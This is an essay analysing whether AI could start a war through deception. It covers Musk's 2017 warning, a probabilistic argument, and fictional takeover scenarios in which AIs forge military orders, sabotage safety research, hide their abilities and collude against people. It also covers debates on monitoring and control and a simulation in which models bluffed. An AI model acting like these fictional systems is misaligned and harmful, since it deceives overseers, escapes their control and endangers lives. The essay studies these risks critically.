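# Could AI start a war by manipulating information? The arguments and the evidence

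## The 2017 warning and the claims inside it

Much of the discussion about AI and war concerns weapons, such as drones that pick their own targets. But an AI system that controls no weapons might also help start a war by misleading the people who control them. Leaders go to war partly because of what they believe, and they get those beliefs from reports, messages and news, all of which AI systems can now write, alter and pass on.

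Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, told a meeting of US state governors in July 2017 that AI could start a war by manipulating information. He spent a minute or two on the idea, near the end of an hour mostly about cars, energy and space travel. His remarks combined several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

### What Musk told the governors

Musk spoke on 15 July at the closing session of the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. When Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, Musk called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. He wanted governments to regulate it before it caused harm. He said people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street, because the danger would seem too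 "ethereal".

The passage on war came later, after John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, asked what political leaders should do about AI. Musk began with recent progress. AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had easily beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, and robots could learn to walk within hours. He said the most dangerous thing was also the hardest to grasp because it was not physical: "kind of a deep intelligence in the network". Such an intelligence could start a war, he said, "just by manipulating information", with fake news, false press releases and spoofed email accounts, which make messages appear to come from someone who did not send them.

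Musk then gave an example, with the caveat "I do not think this actually occurred". In 2014 a missile had brought down a Malaysia Airlines passenger jet over eastern Ukraine, sharply raising tensions between Russia and the European Union. Musk imagined an AI with the goal of maximising the value of a portfolio of stocks. One way to do it, as quoted in NBC News' *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*, would be "to go long on defense, short on consumer, start a war". Going long means buying shares in the expectation that they will rise, and going short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. If war lifts the shares of arms makers and sinks those of companies that sell to consumers, a trader who knew a war was coming, or could start one, could profit from both. In Musk's example, the AI starts a war by hacking the server that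 routes an airline's aircraft, sending a jet over a war zone, and passing on an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead.

GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting* described the portfolio as already heavy with defence stocks. In Musk's own version, the goal is only to increase a portfolio's value, and the AI chooses defence stocks as part of its plan. The person who set the goal therefore need not have had war, or even the arms industry, in mind.

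Musk had told nearly the same story the year before, in Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*. He said there that the biggest risk was an AI following the will of the people who set its "utility function", the measure that a system tries to maximise, when those people had not thought it through, rather than an AI that would "develop a will of its own". His example, as Fortune (2016) reported, was also an investment fund whose AI shorts consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war. The danger in the 2017 speech therefore comes from an investment goal with no limits on how the AI may pursue it, not from hostility to humanity.

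The plan in the example rests on one break-in and one lie, told to soldiers who have a missile launcher and little time to check. Oddly, it involves no fake news, spoofed email or press release. It also assumes that pilots and air traffic controllers would accept the new route. The example ends with the crash. The real disaster did raise tensions, as Musk said, but Russia and the European Union did not go to war over it.

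Hickenlooper described the governors' reaction by saying "you could have heard a pin drop", according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was less convinced. He said that if someone described a colourless, odourless gas that could explode, people would demand a ban, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what rules Musk wanted beyond "slow down". Musk answered that a new agency should first gain "insight" into what AI companies were doing, and write rules once it understood. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) reported that AI researchers replied to the speech within days.

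The speech offers very little evidence for the warning. Musk said he had seen the most advanced AI, and he cited a board game and some walking robots. Both were signs of fast progress, but neither had anything to do with deceiving people. The warning was a conjecture about systems that did not exist in 2017.

### The September posts

Musk returned to the subject of war on 4 September 2017, in a series of Twitter posts. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had just said that the country that led in AI would rule the world. Musk linked to the story and wrote that competition between nations for "AI superiority" was, in his opinion, the "most likely cause of WW3". *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause* (Gajanan, 2017) reported that he named China and Russia and expected every country with strong computer science to follow. He added that governments would take AI from companies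 "at gunpoint, if necessary".

Another user expressed worry about an automated third world war. Musk replied that "one of the AI's", rather than a country's leaders, might start the war if the AI decided that a pre-emptive strike was the "most probable path to victory" (Irish News, 2017).

These posts describe different dangers from the July speech, which was about false information. A race between states could lead to war without any AI deceiving anyone or malfunctioning. Musk did not spell out how, but one possibility is that a state attacks a rival before the rival gets too far ahead. The AI that strikes first does not deceive anyone either. It must already command weapons, or advise someone who does, and it attacks because it calculates that striking first gives the best odds of winning.

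### Four claims in one scenario

For the July scenario to come true, an AI system would have to act to bring about a war because a war would serve one of its goals, though it would not need to feel anything. It would then have to gain access to the systems its plan depends on, which in Musk's example are an airline's routing server and some line of communication to an armed force.

It would also have to fool the right people. A fake that deceives a million social media users may never trouble a general who has satellite pictures, but one deceived officer at a missile battery could kill everyone on an aircraft. Finally, fooling those people would have to be enough to start a war. Leaders who believe a false report can still wait for confirmation, telephone the other side, or decide the matter is not worth fighting over.

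Because all four have to hold, their probabilities multiply:

P(war) = P(motive) × P(access, given motive) × P(deception, given motive and access) × P(war, given all three)

If each of the four factors were one half, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of the whole scenario would be one sixteenth, or about 6%. If each were 90%, it would be about 66%. The scenario can therefore be much less likely than any single step, and one factor close to zero makes it very unlikely however high the others are.

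That calculation covers only one attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Real attempts would not be independent. People who have just caught one fake look harder at the next, which lowers that chance. But if the world is already tense, a failed attempt might add to the tension and raise it.

Musk's example mainly addresses the first two claims, by giving the AI a motive and outlining how it could gain access. He assumed that the soldiers would believe the tip and that the crash would lead to war.

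### Language models, agents and what a network adds

The AI systems at the centre of today's debate are mostly large language models. Developers train such a model on a vast amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of a text, and software adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. Further training gets it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The resulting system writes text in response to text, and its most familiar form is the chatbot. This training does not guarantee that what the model writes is true.

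An AI agent is a model that someone has given tools and a goal. The model writes a command, for instance to open a web page or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write its next command. This loop can run for many steps with little or no human direction. Musk's imaginary investor would be an agent because it trades shares, breaks into a server and sends a message to pursue one goal.

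The system in his speech was dangerous in large part because it was "in the network". A connected system can send a message to another continent as easily as to the next room, and much faster than a person could write it. It can also run many copies of itself, so it can make a thousand telephone calls at once, while a human impostor can make only one. Because news, email, telephone calls and much intelligence work now depend on computer networks, a system on those networks has access to the channels by which people learn what is happening.

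Musk gave an example of reach in the same session, when a governor asked him about the security of connected cars. He said one of the biggest risks with self-driving cars was a "fleet-wide hack", in which someone who broke in once could send every self-driving Tesla in the country to Rhode Island as a prank. His remedy was a button in each car that cuts the link to the servers and that no software can override.

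Connecting an AI system to the internet does not give it control of the other systems there. It would not automatically have the password to an airline's server or a military command post. The people it targets can also use the same networks to check what they are told. For example, a minister who gets a strange message from a foreign colleague can call the colleague's office and ask about it.

AlphaGo, Musk's best example in 2017, could only play Go. As of December 2026, general-purpose models write fluent text and working software. As agents, they often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Related systems copy people's voices and faces. Intelligence analysts consult chatbots, and in 2026 AI systems were involved in intrusions into real computer networks.

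### Four routes from AI to war

Musk's scenario is one of at least four ways AI and false information could lead to war. The others depend on different facts.

*AI-initiated deception* is Musk's case: an AI system deceives people in pursuit of its objective, without anyone having asked for the deception. The objective may still come from a person. In Musk's example, the investor asked for profit, and the AI produced the false tip on its own. If the investor had asked for the tip, the case would belong under the next heading. All four claims have to hold on this route. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes a simulation that provides an actual example of such deception. Three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match. The models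 sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack, and Payne describes these attempts at deception as spontaneous. However, the rules left room for bluffing, and the only parties deceived were other models in a game.

*AI-assisted deception* means that a state, a group or a person uses AI to make or spread false information. People supply the motive, so it doesn't matter whether the AI would want a war. In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging service Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and used AI to impersonate him. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable obtained by CBS News (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*). Goldman (2025) reported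 that the voicemails imitated Rubio's voice. Nothing suggests that the impostor was trying to start a war, but the episode shows that an unknown person with a false account was able to get messages to foreign ministers.

In *AI error*, an AI system produces a false statement that nobody intended, and people act on it. This requires no break-in, because people use the system in their own work. In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces in the Middle East had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship earlier that year, after an intelligence report indicated that it was carrying parts related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials found the mistake and called off the operation. One anonymous source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China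 ship* (2026). That is one person's judgement, and the whole account rests on four anonymous sources. The US command responsible for the region had not commented when the story appeared.

*Escalatory advice* can cause harm even when everyone has the facts right. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and here an AI system consulted in a crisis recommends or chooses more forceful action. The harm depends on whether leaders follow the advice. In Payne's simulation, no model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any of the 21 games, even under acute pressure; the most that any of them did was reduce the level of violence. Deadlines also changed the models' behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. Payne describes it as looking passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons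 when a deadline threatened it with defeat. The models were playing heads of state themselves, so there was no human leader who could reject their advice.

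## The argument that an AI would start a war on purpose

Musk told the governors a story but left them to work out most of the reasoning. Other writers, some of them years before his speech, have given reasons why a capable AI system might trick people into a war that nobody had asked for. This part of the debate is all theory or fiction, and it concerns only AI-initiated deception. It can show what would have to be true for a war to start this way, but not that any system has tried to start one.

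### Five premises

The argument runs like this:

1. A capable AI system pursues an objective that its makers specified badly or never intended.
2. A war, or the distraction a war causes, serves that objective better than the system's other options.
3. The system can act on the networks that carry orders, intelligence and news.
4. It can deceive the people who decide on war, well enough that they start one.
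5. Nobody stops it in time.

If all five premises are true, there will be a war. Premises 1 and 2 supply the motive in Musk's story, and premise 4 covers both the deception and the decision to fight.

A system can have a bad objective because its owner asks for the wrong thing, like Musk's investor, who asks for profit but does not rule out war. Training can also produce an objective that nobody asked for. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 about a fictional American company called OpenBrain, training rewards a model called Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at hard tasks. It also rewards honesty, but outside a few checkable areas it cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up strongly inclined to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats its rules much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations.

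The argument that a war could help such a system usually starts from Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), which argued that systems with very different goals would tend to do some of the same things to reach them. They would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because a system cannot finish what it was doing if people switch it off or reprogram it. A "drive" here is a "tendency which will be present unless specifically counteracted" (Wikipedia, *Instrumental convergence*), not an urge. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website Self-Aware Systems, adds that systems would copy themselves and spread the copies out, so that losing one would matter less.

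A conflict could serve these purposes by distracting the people who would otherwise switch the system off, weakening the armies that could destroy its computers, or persuading generals to give it more control. But none of Omohundro's drives is a drive to make war, and self-protection is also a reason to avoid war. Critics think the idea claims too much. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, takes it to mean that a system's goal always justifies the means, so that a chess computer would threaten anything in the way of a win, including people. "Always" is stronger than the definition requires, because a drive is only a tendency and developers could counteract it, though they may not succeed.

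The best evidence in this literature that an AI could gain access to networks comes from thefts by human hackers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cite the $1.46 billion that hackers stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, and the millions that others took through the SWIFT banking network a decade earlier. An AI system with the same skills could presumably do the same. But premise 3 requires access to something closer to a military command network than to a cryptocurrency exchange.

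The idea that an AI could deceive the right people owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he listed six "superpowers", skills that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One was social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, such an AI could use this skill to escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it wanted.

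Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. If a system could manipulate people that well, premise 4 would be close to true by definition, and the argument would be about whether any system will ever reach that level. Fooling a single officer once would take far less skill. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a web page describing a takeover by social engineering and long-term planning, claims only that such scenarios become possible once AI has certain dangerous capabilities. It does not claim that they become likely.

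Premise 5 depends as much on people as on the machine. In *AI 2027*, the company catches Agent-4. An older model finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. In one of the two endings, an oversight committee then votes six to four to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Better preparation could also change the odds. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions stronger internet security and compulsory checks at laboratories that make DNA.

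### War in three published scenarios

*AI 2027*, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a short story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer all follow an AI from the laboratory to the end of human control, but the AI starts a war only in Clymer's story.

In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a model called U3 has secretly taken over its developer's data centres and is working on biological weapons. Submarine crews and fighter pilots could survive those weapons and strike back, so U3 first sets the United States and China against each other. It plants a message asking an assistant in the Chinese leadership's compound for a memo about invading Taiwan in three months. The assistant writes the memo and leaves it in the specified office, where a CIA informant collects it. After several weeks of similar tricks, the CIA is confident that the invasion is coming. Meanwhile,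 Chinese leaders receive false reports that the United States plans to attack their AI supply chains, which fit the visible growth of American forces in the Pacific.

U3 then calls an American warship in a commander's voice and orders a strike on a Chinese base. The officer checks the authentication codes, which match, and approves the strike. The president is surprised too, but he decides not to admit a mistake to the voters and gets Congress to authorise force. Within two weeks, both countries have used up most of their long-range conventional missiles. U3 had aimed for a nuclear war, but security officials are suspicious about how the fighting began, and a nuclear exchange looks less and less likely.

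This story is the closest published match to Musk's fear, but its war only prepares the way for the plague that does most of the killing. Lies alone do not start the war, either. U3 also controls military communications and has the correct codes, and the president's own choice turns one strike into a war. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction, and says his guesses are "probably wildly off".

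In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems exploit the fear of a war between the United States and China, but the war never happens. A successor model, Agent-5, convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems tell Beijing the same about the Americans. Commanders who had been uneasy about removing people from military decisions now bring AI into the armed forces faster. After a huge arms build-up, the AIs propose a peace deal in which one shared system replaces both sides' models. The deal is a sham that covers a bargain the AIs have made between themselves to avoid fighting each other. In 2030, the shared system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

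Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, deceives people throughout. It hides its abilities, earns wages by posing as freelance programmers, and makes its scams look like the work of North Korean hackers. But it doesn't try to start a war. It sees war as a danger, because people might fight one "that destroys most of the computers", and it still needs human workers to mine metals and make chips. It releases a virus that causes cancer, and people come to depend on it for treatment.

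Sable's North Korean disguise carries a risk that the story does not explore. A government that blames a foreign state for an AI's break-in might retaliate, and the AI would then have helped cause a war it had strong reasons to avoid.

Three stories are weak evidence of what a real system would do. They are also not independent, since Clymer thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*. But all these writers were trying to imagine how an AI could defeat humanity. If starting a war had looked like an obviously good move, more of them would probably have had the AI do it.

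*AI 2027* treats war as something that governments might choose. In its more hopeful ending, China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown in AI development. The *AI 2027* website says the race could end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains the reasoning through an analogy with nuclear weapons, in which a country that hears its rival will have them next year must either surrender or gamble on destroying the rival's programme. This could happen without any AI lying. It is the danger Musk described in his September posts, and it does not support the scenario he described in July.

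### Multiplying the premises

The argument needs all five premises at once. Suppose each has a probability of one half, a number invented for the arithmetic and not an estimate:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125

That is about 3%, taken here to cover one system over its working life. The period matters because 3% a year is a far greater danger than 3% a century.

The calculation is right only if one half is the probability of each premise *given that the earlier ones are true*. People tend to judge each premise on its own, and then multiplying can go badly wrong, because one underlying fact may make several premises true together. Capability is a good candidate. Imagine an even chance that the system turns out to be extremely capable. If it does, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Taken singly, every premise still has a probability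 of one half. But the probability of all five is now:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

This is about 30%, nearly ten times the first answer.

Greater capability can also make some premises more likely and others less likely. An extremely capable system would find it easier to break into networks and fool people, but it would also have more alternatives to war. Suppose premise 2 has a 10% chance of being true for the extremely capable system and a 90% chance for the other one, with everything else unchanged. The total then falls back to about 3%. If we know only that each of five premises has a probability of one half, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

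There may also be many systems. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines a version of *AI 2027* in which OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind. If *n* systems each have an independent probability *p* of starting a war, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 3.125%, ten systems give 27% and fifty give 80%.

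Real systems would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and their models may share the same flaws. Suppose there is an even chance that the usual training methods never produce a dangerous objective in any system. Each system can still have a 3% chance of starting a war, but the chance that at least one of fifty does so falls from 80% to 48%, and it cannot exceed 50% however many systems there are. More systems might also reduce the danger if some of them exposed the others. In Clymer's story, a rival AI accuses U3, but officials dismiss the warning because companies that are behind have an incentive to call the leader reckless.

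Multiplying the probabilities also makes the answer depend on how many premises someone divides the argument into. If each premise is split in two and all ten pieces are given a probability of one half, the result drops to 0.1%, although nothing in the world has changed. A sceptic could make almost any event look extremely unlikely this way. A single chain of premises also leaves out all the other ways the same outcome could happen.

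Failing to multiply the probabilities of each step leads to the opposite mistake, which is overestimating the chance of the whole story. A detailed story can feel likely when every step seems plausible, although adding details can't make it more probable. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this mistake by having Sable try many plans at once. They write, "One of these plans works; it doesn't matter which," which expresses the formula for repeated attempts in words. They compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can tell who will lose even though nobody can predict the moves.

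That is a reasonable way to argue that AI would cause human extinction, provided one accepts that the AI would be so much more capable than people, because many different paths could lead to extinction. It gives much less support to the claim that an AI would start a war. A war would be one of the AI's moves, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict those moves. Someone could accept everything in their book and still think an AI-made war unlikely.

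### Would a war serve the AI?

A war could destroy the power supplies and chips that an AI depends on. Data centres would also be targets. In *AI 2027* the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack China's data centres, and missiles hit data centres in the war Clymer describes. If an AI protected itself and gathered resources, as Omohundro expected, it would have good reason to keep the power stations running and the chip factories open.

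But a short war far from the data centres might do an AI little harm. U3 can risk a large one because it has hidden bases with batteries, AI chips and manufacturing equipment. A system with a short-term objective might have no reason to care about the chip supply at all. Musk's trading system needs its shares to rise before someone values the portfolio. If its objective doesn't cover the following year, a ruined economy that year doesn't count against the plan.

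This reply preserves premise 2 but makes the other premises harder to satisfy. A system that plans years ahead would be better at engineering a war but would also have more to lose from one. The short-term trader would have to be very good at deceiving generals while ignoring everything after the end of the quarter. Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, so such a system is possible, but nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce one.

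The other problem with premise 2 is that a system able to start a war by deception could probably achieve its goals with less effort. It could earn money, steal it, or make itself so useful that people gave it control. Agent-5 does the last of these in *AI 2027*. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but people might still shut it down, so it gives good advice, trades favours and waits. Bostrom also listed biased information flows among the ways a superintelligence might gain power, but thought such methods might be unnecessarily slow.

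An AI may not have time to wait, though. Its developers might be about to replace it, or a rival might be catching up. U3 turns to violence because its competitors are growing stronger and people take too long to make decisions. A less capable system might also have fewer choices, since forging a message takes much less skill than inventing a weapon.

Even an AI in a hurry would have other quick options, such as copying itself to another computer. War becomes attractive only if the system is short of time, can fool an armed force, and has no easier way to reach its goal. Those conditions could all hold at once, but needing all three makes premise 2 the weakest of the five. A milder version, that an AI might want only a crisis to keep people busy for a few days, is easier to defend. Such a crisis can turn into a war that nobody planned.

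### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) question what an AI could do, whatever its motives. They argue that talk of superintelligence confuses capability with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. According to a summary of the paper, human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. A brilliant system with no access to anything important would have very little power.

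They therefore expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They have in mind many methods besides putting a person in charge of each decision, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its job requires. A trading program, for example, needs market prices and a brokerage account. Under least privilege, it would have no connection to an airline's servers, and to reach them it would have to break in from outside, past other people's defences.

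*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related point. Bostrom thought that a small gain in brain power had given humans their great power over nature. Davis replied that a much larger gain, before humans appeared, had brought no such power. Bostrom had also compared a supercomputer and people to a man and a mouse. Davis asked whether they might be more like an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice.

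These objections are good ones against an AI that builds its own arsenal but weaker against an AI that lies, because armies already exist and a system that misleads the people in command can use those armies' power for as long as it is believed. The distinction between intelligence and power is still useful because it draws attention to whether the system could reach those people and whether they would check what it told them. Least privilege and monitoring would help with both.

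How well the safeguards work depends on whether people keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as an account of current AI, a prediction about its future and a prescription for how to treat it. Whether the prediction comes true depends partly on whether people follow the prescription. The generals in *AI 2027* don't follow it. They give up human control because they believe the enemy is about to gain an advantage.

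oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replied a year later that the essay has significant flaws, and that it remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain why people share it, but it is no reason to think it false. Narayanan and Kapoor's own companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is more helpful about why the disagreement persists. They write that opposed worldviews can "each seem tautological to those who subscribe to them". When a company catches a misbehaving system, one side concludes that controls work, and the other concludes that the next system will be harder to catch.

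### The 2017 replies and the view that AI is a tool

The oldest objection is that AI is only a tool and has no aims. Several of the five experts quoted in Scharping's article after Musk's speech made it in their replies. All five were responding to Musk's general claim that AI threatened human existence, and none of them discussed an AI starting a war with false information.

Two of the experts made forecasts. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, had surveyed 300 leading researchers and said that most of them expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, thought the developments that worried Musk were probably at least 30 to 50 years away. Neither period has ended, and there is no agreed test for a machine "as smart as humans", but after nine years both estimates look much too long. Scharping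 wrote in the same article that an AI that excelled at chess would fail miserably if asked to describe a chair. Today's models can do that easily, and they can also write working software.

Walsh concluded that the problem did not need immediate attention, but this depended on his forecast, which now looks wrong. He also expected safety researchers to have worked out the safeguards before superintelligence arrived. They may still do so, but probably have much less time than he assumed. Ford was more accurate about nearer dangers. He expected advances in specialised AI, including its use in cybercrime and cyberwarfare, to have a dramatic impact within two decades.

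The experts' arguments don't depend on dates. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said scheming AIs existed only in fiction and real AI was a tool. Fei-Fei Li, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, said there were "no independent machine values", only human ones. In an essay that Fox News quoted that September, Walsh wrote that the Go program AlphaGo would not wake up and decide to take over the planet, because "It's not in its code".

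Musk could have accepted nearly all of this, since his trading system has no will of its own either. It is dangerous because it chooses its own steps towards its owner's goal. Walsh was right about AlphaGo, but programmers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line, so reading its code would not reveal what it will do. The models in Payne's simulation, for instance, bluffed without being programmed to.

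The tool objection is right that most AI systems do roughly what people ask, but premise 1 requires only one that goes badly wrong on something important. Calling AI a tool doesn't settle how often that will happen. The belief that AI is just a tool might also make a rogue system harder to catch. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, intelligence agencies notice Sable's break-ins but blame human hackers using AI, because "Everyone knows that AIs are just tools".

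Etzioni wanted researchers to build "AI guardians" that would monitor other AI systems and help ensure they obeyed human laws and values. This proposal aims to make premise 5 false, and it is in slight tension with his view that only fictional AIs cause trouble of their own. The guardians would also have to be capable enough to understand what the other systems are doing. In *AI 2027*, the company uses several older models to watch the newest one, but most are too weak to follow what it is doing, and the only one that could is working with it.

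Raja Chatila, who chaired an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, thought the greater risk was putting economic growth and shareholder value above the good of society. He was talking about companies, but Musk's trading system has the same fault to a greater degree. According to Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk's Warnings About Artificial Intelligence*, François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, wrote that AI made a few existing threats worse and that it was unclear whether it created any new ones. His remark fits people who use AI to forge messages or spread false reports, which are old threats, but an AI that deceived for its own ends would be a new one.

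Ford called Musk's concerns legitimate but opposed immediate regulation, arguing mainly that the United States must not fall behind China. This is a serious policy argument, and it also makes premise 5 more likely to be true. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps Agent-4 running for the same reason, even after the company's own researchers have warned that it is working against them.

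## Theories of how false information could lead to war

Leaders often hold false beliefs but seldom start wars over them, so an AI system, or a person using one, might fool a country's leader completely without causing a war. Some political science theories of why leaders go to war show which false beliefs are dangerous and how large an error has to be to matter. Because these theories concern what a leader believes, not where the belief came from, they apply equally to AI-initiated deception, AI-assisted deception and AI error. They are less relevant to escalatory advice, which doesn't depend on a false belief.

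### Lies about who would win

War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree on the eventual settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple model of bargaining to explain what stops them.

Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide, such as territory, and the whole of it is worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. The war costs A an amount *a* and costs B an amount *b*, in the same units as the territory. On average, then, A gets *p* − *a* from a war and B gets 1 − *p* − *b*. A prefers any share above *p* − *a* to fighting. B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever:

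p − a < A's share < p + b

Because war always costs something, this range always exists, and its width is *a* + *b*. (The model assumes that neither leader enjoys gambling with the stakes. Fearon thought Hitler a possible exception.)

Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, and the war would do 0.10 of damage to A and 0.15 to B. A will accept anything above 0.50 and B will concede up to 0.75, so they can agree on any deal in between. Now suppose a deception, perhaps forged reports that half of B's missiles don't work, convinces A's leaders that their chance is 90%. A now demands at least 0.80. B knows its missiles work and still offers at most 0.75, so there is no deal that both would accept.

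If *p′* is A's false estimate, the range disappears when *p′* − *a* is greater than *p* + *b*, which is the same as:

p′ − p > a + b

For a false belief to cause war, it has to exceed the truth by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. In the example, the error is 0.30 and the costs are 0.25. If the forgery had raised A's estimate only to 80%, both sides would still have preferred any share between 0.70 and 0.75 to war.

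That condition is hard to meet when war is terrible. If each side expected to lose at least half the value of the prize by fighting, no lie about the odds could eliminate the range of settlements both would accept, because an estimate of a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. The condition is easier to meet if the deceiver misleads both sides. If A and B each overestimate their own chance of winning by 0.15, the effect is the same as if one of them overestimated it by 0.30.

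Lies too small to rule out a deal under the *a* + *b* rule can still cause war if A doesn't negotiate. In another version of Fearon's model, A takes as much as it thinks B will tolerate. If A overrates its chance of winning by 0.05, it takes 0.80 when B's limit is 0.75, and B fights. A false report about B's willingness to fight can have the same effect. If A believes that war would cost B 0.35 when the true figure is 0.15, A will take up to 0.95.

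B could truthfully tell A that it has working missiles, but A knows that B would say the same if it had none. Fearon showed that A should learn nothing from a statement that B can make without effort or risk. Leaders pay more attention to acts that require resources or carry risk, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. A deceiver following this model would therefore forge evidence of troop movements rather than a threatening speech.

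Fearon illustrates disagreement about strength with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the two estimates add up to 140%, and a deal was possible only if the expected costs of war exceeded 40% of the value of what was at stake. This disagreement did not require forged information. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia than Russia had about Japan, and could not reveal its strengths without weakening its attack.

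False information about a state's future strength might also lead to war. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now, which political scientists call preventive war. Forged evidence of a secret weapons programme could create the same fear of future demands, even if leaders had no need to decide quickly.

### Lies about an imminent attack

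A leader who fears an attack tonight has a different problem. Call the loss from striking first *L*₁ and the loss from being struck first *L*₂, and let *q* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Striking costs *L*₁ for certain. Waiting costs *L*₂ if the attack comes and, to keep things simple, nothing if it doesn't, so the expected loss from waiting is *q* × *L*₂. A leader who wants the smallest expected loss strikes when:

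q > L₁ / L₂

Suppose a leader would lose 20 units by striking first and 100 by being struck first. Striking first has the lower expected loss if the chance of being attacked is above 20%. If a hoax raises the leader's estimate of that chance from 5% to 30%, the expected loss from waiting rises from 5 to 30, and the leader attacks a country that had no plans to strike.

Now suppose both sides have weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so that striking first helps only a little and leads to a loss of 80. The threshold rises to 80%, and the same hoax no longer triggers a strike. A large first-strike advantage is dangerous because a leader needs so little convincing to attack. In the first case, the leader strikes despite believing there is a 70% chance that no attack is coming.

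The leader's starting estimate of the chance of an attack matters just as much. By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds of an attack by how many times likelier the report is if an attack is coming than if it is not. To raise the estimate from 5% to 20%, the report has to be about five times likelier if an attack is coming. In calm relations, where the leader starts at one in a thousand, it has to be about 250 times likelier to raise the estimate to 20%. A forgery that would raise the estimate enough in a crisis could therefore fail to do so a month earlier, when relations were calm.

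The reasoning above leaves out the option of checking the information. A leader who has an hour to check by telephone is usually better off doing so before acting, unless missiles could land within that hour.

First-strike advantages also shrink the bargaining range. If the costs are the same as before, but A wins 70% of the time when it attacks first and 50% when B does, then A must get more than 0.60 to leave B alone, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.65. The range narrows from 0.25 to 0.05. A lie that raises A's estimate of its chance of winning with a first strike from 70% to 76% would close it.

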